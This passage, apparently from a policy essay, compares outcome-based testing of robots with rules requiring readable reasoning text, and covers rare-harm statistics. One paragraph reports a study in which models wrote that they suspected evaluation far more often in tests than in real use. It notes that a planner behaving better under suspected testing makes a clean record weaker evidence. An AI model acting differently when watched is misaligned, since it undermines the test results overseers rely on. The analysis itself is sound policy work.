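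Testing a robot's results has several advantages. People can measure harmful outcomes more directly than a language model's intentions, because force sensors and cameras record what the robot does. Every company could take the same test, including those whose robots write nothing, and no company would have to reveal its design. Developers would have no incentive to make the text sound safe. The test would also catch failures that readable text hides, such as TacitVLA's miscounted button presses.

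It also fits existing law, since the Machinery Regulation mostly describes the hazards manufacturers must prevent and lets them choose the design. It might also gain support from people who wouldn't back a text rule. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called fears about AI a "distraction" but said AI labs should be accountable for any damage their rogue agents cause.

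The coordination problem may also be smaller for ordinary robot accidents. If a robot burns its owner, the manufacturer faces the lawsuit and the lost sales, so it gets much of the benefit of preventing the burn. With evidence that readable text prevents burns, it would have reason to act without its competitors' promises. If readable text doesn't prevent them, the manufacturer should spend the money on better sensors.

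The main weakness is rare harm. If a robot completes $n$ representative tasks without hurting anyone, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below $p$ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A tester needs about 30,000 runs without an accident to show that a robot's accident rate is below one in 10,000 runs. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or a little over five days for 20 robots working around the clock. For one in a million, the same 20 robots would need about 17 months. A software update could change the robot's behaviour and make the tester start again. Simulation is faster, but it only covers the accidents someone has thought to simulate.

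Planners pose a different problem, because a capable model may notice that it is being tested. Exame reports that in OpenAI's November study of six models, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. If a planner behaves better when it suspects a test, its clean record is weaker evidence than the formula implies. OpenAI could measure this suspicion only because the models wrote it down.

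The requirements could reasonably differ for a robot's controller and its planner. A controller that picks up plates could be judged mainly by tests of its results. Reasoning text would be up to the developer, but anyone who claims that the text makes the robot safer would have to support the claim with a causal test. A frontier model that plans the robot's day should meet whatever terms its developer accepts for language models, including outside access to its reasoning. Only a few companies currently build such planners, and some of them already attend the same meetings.
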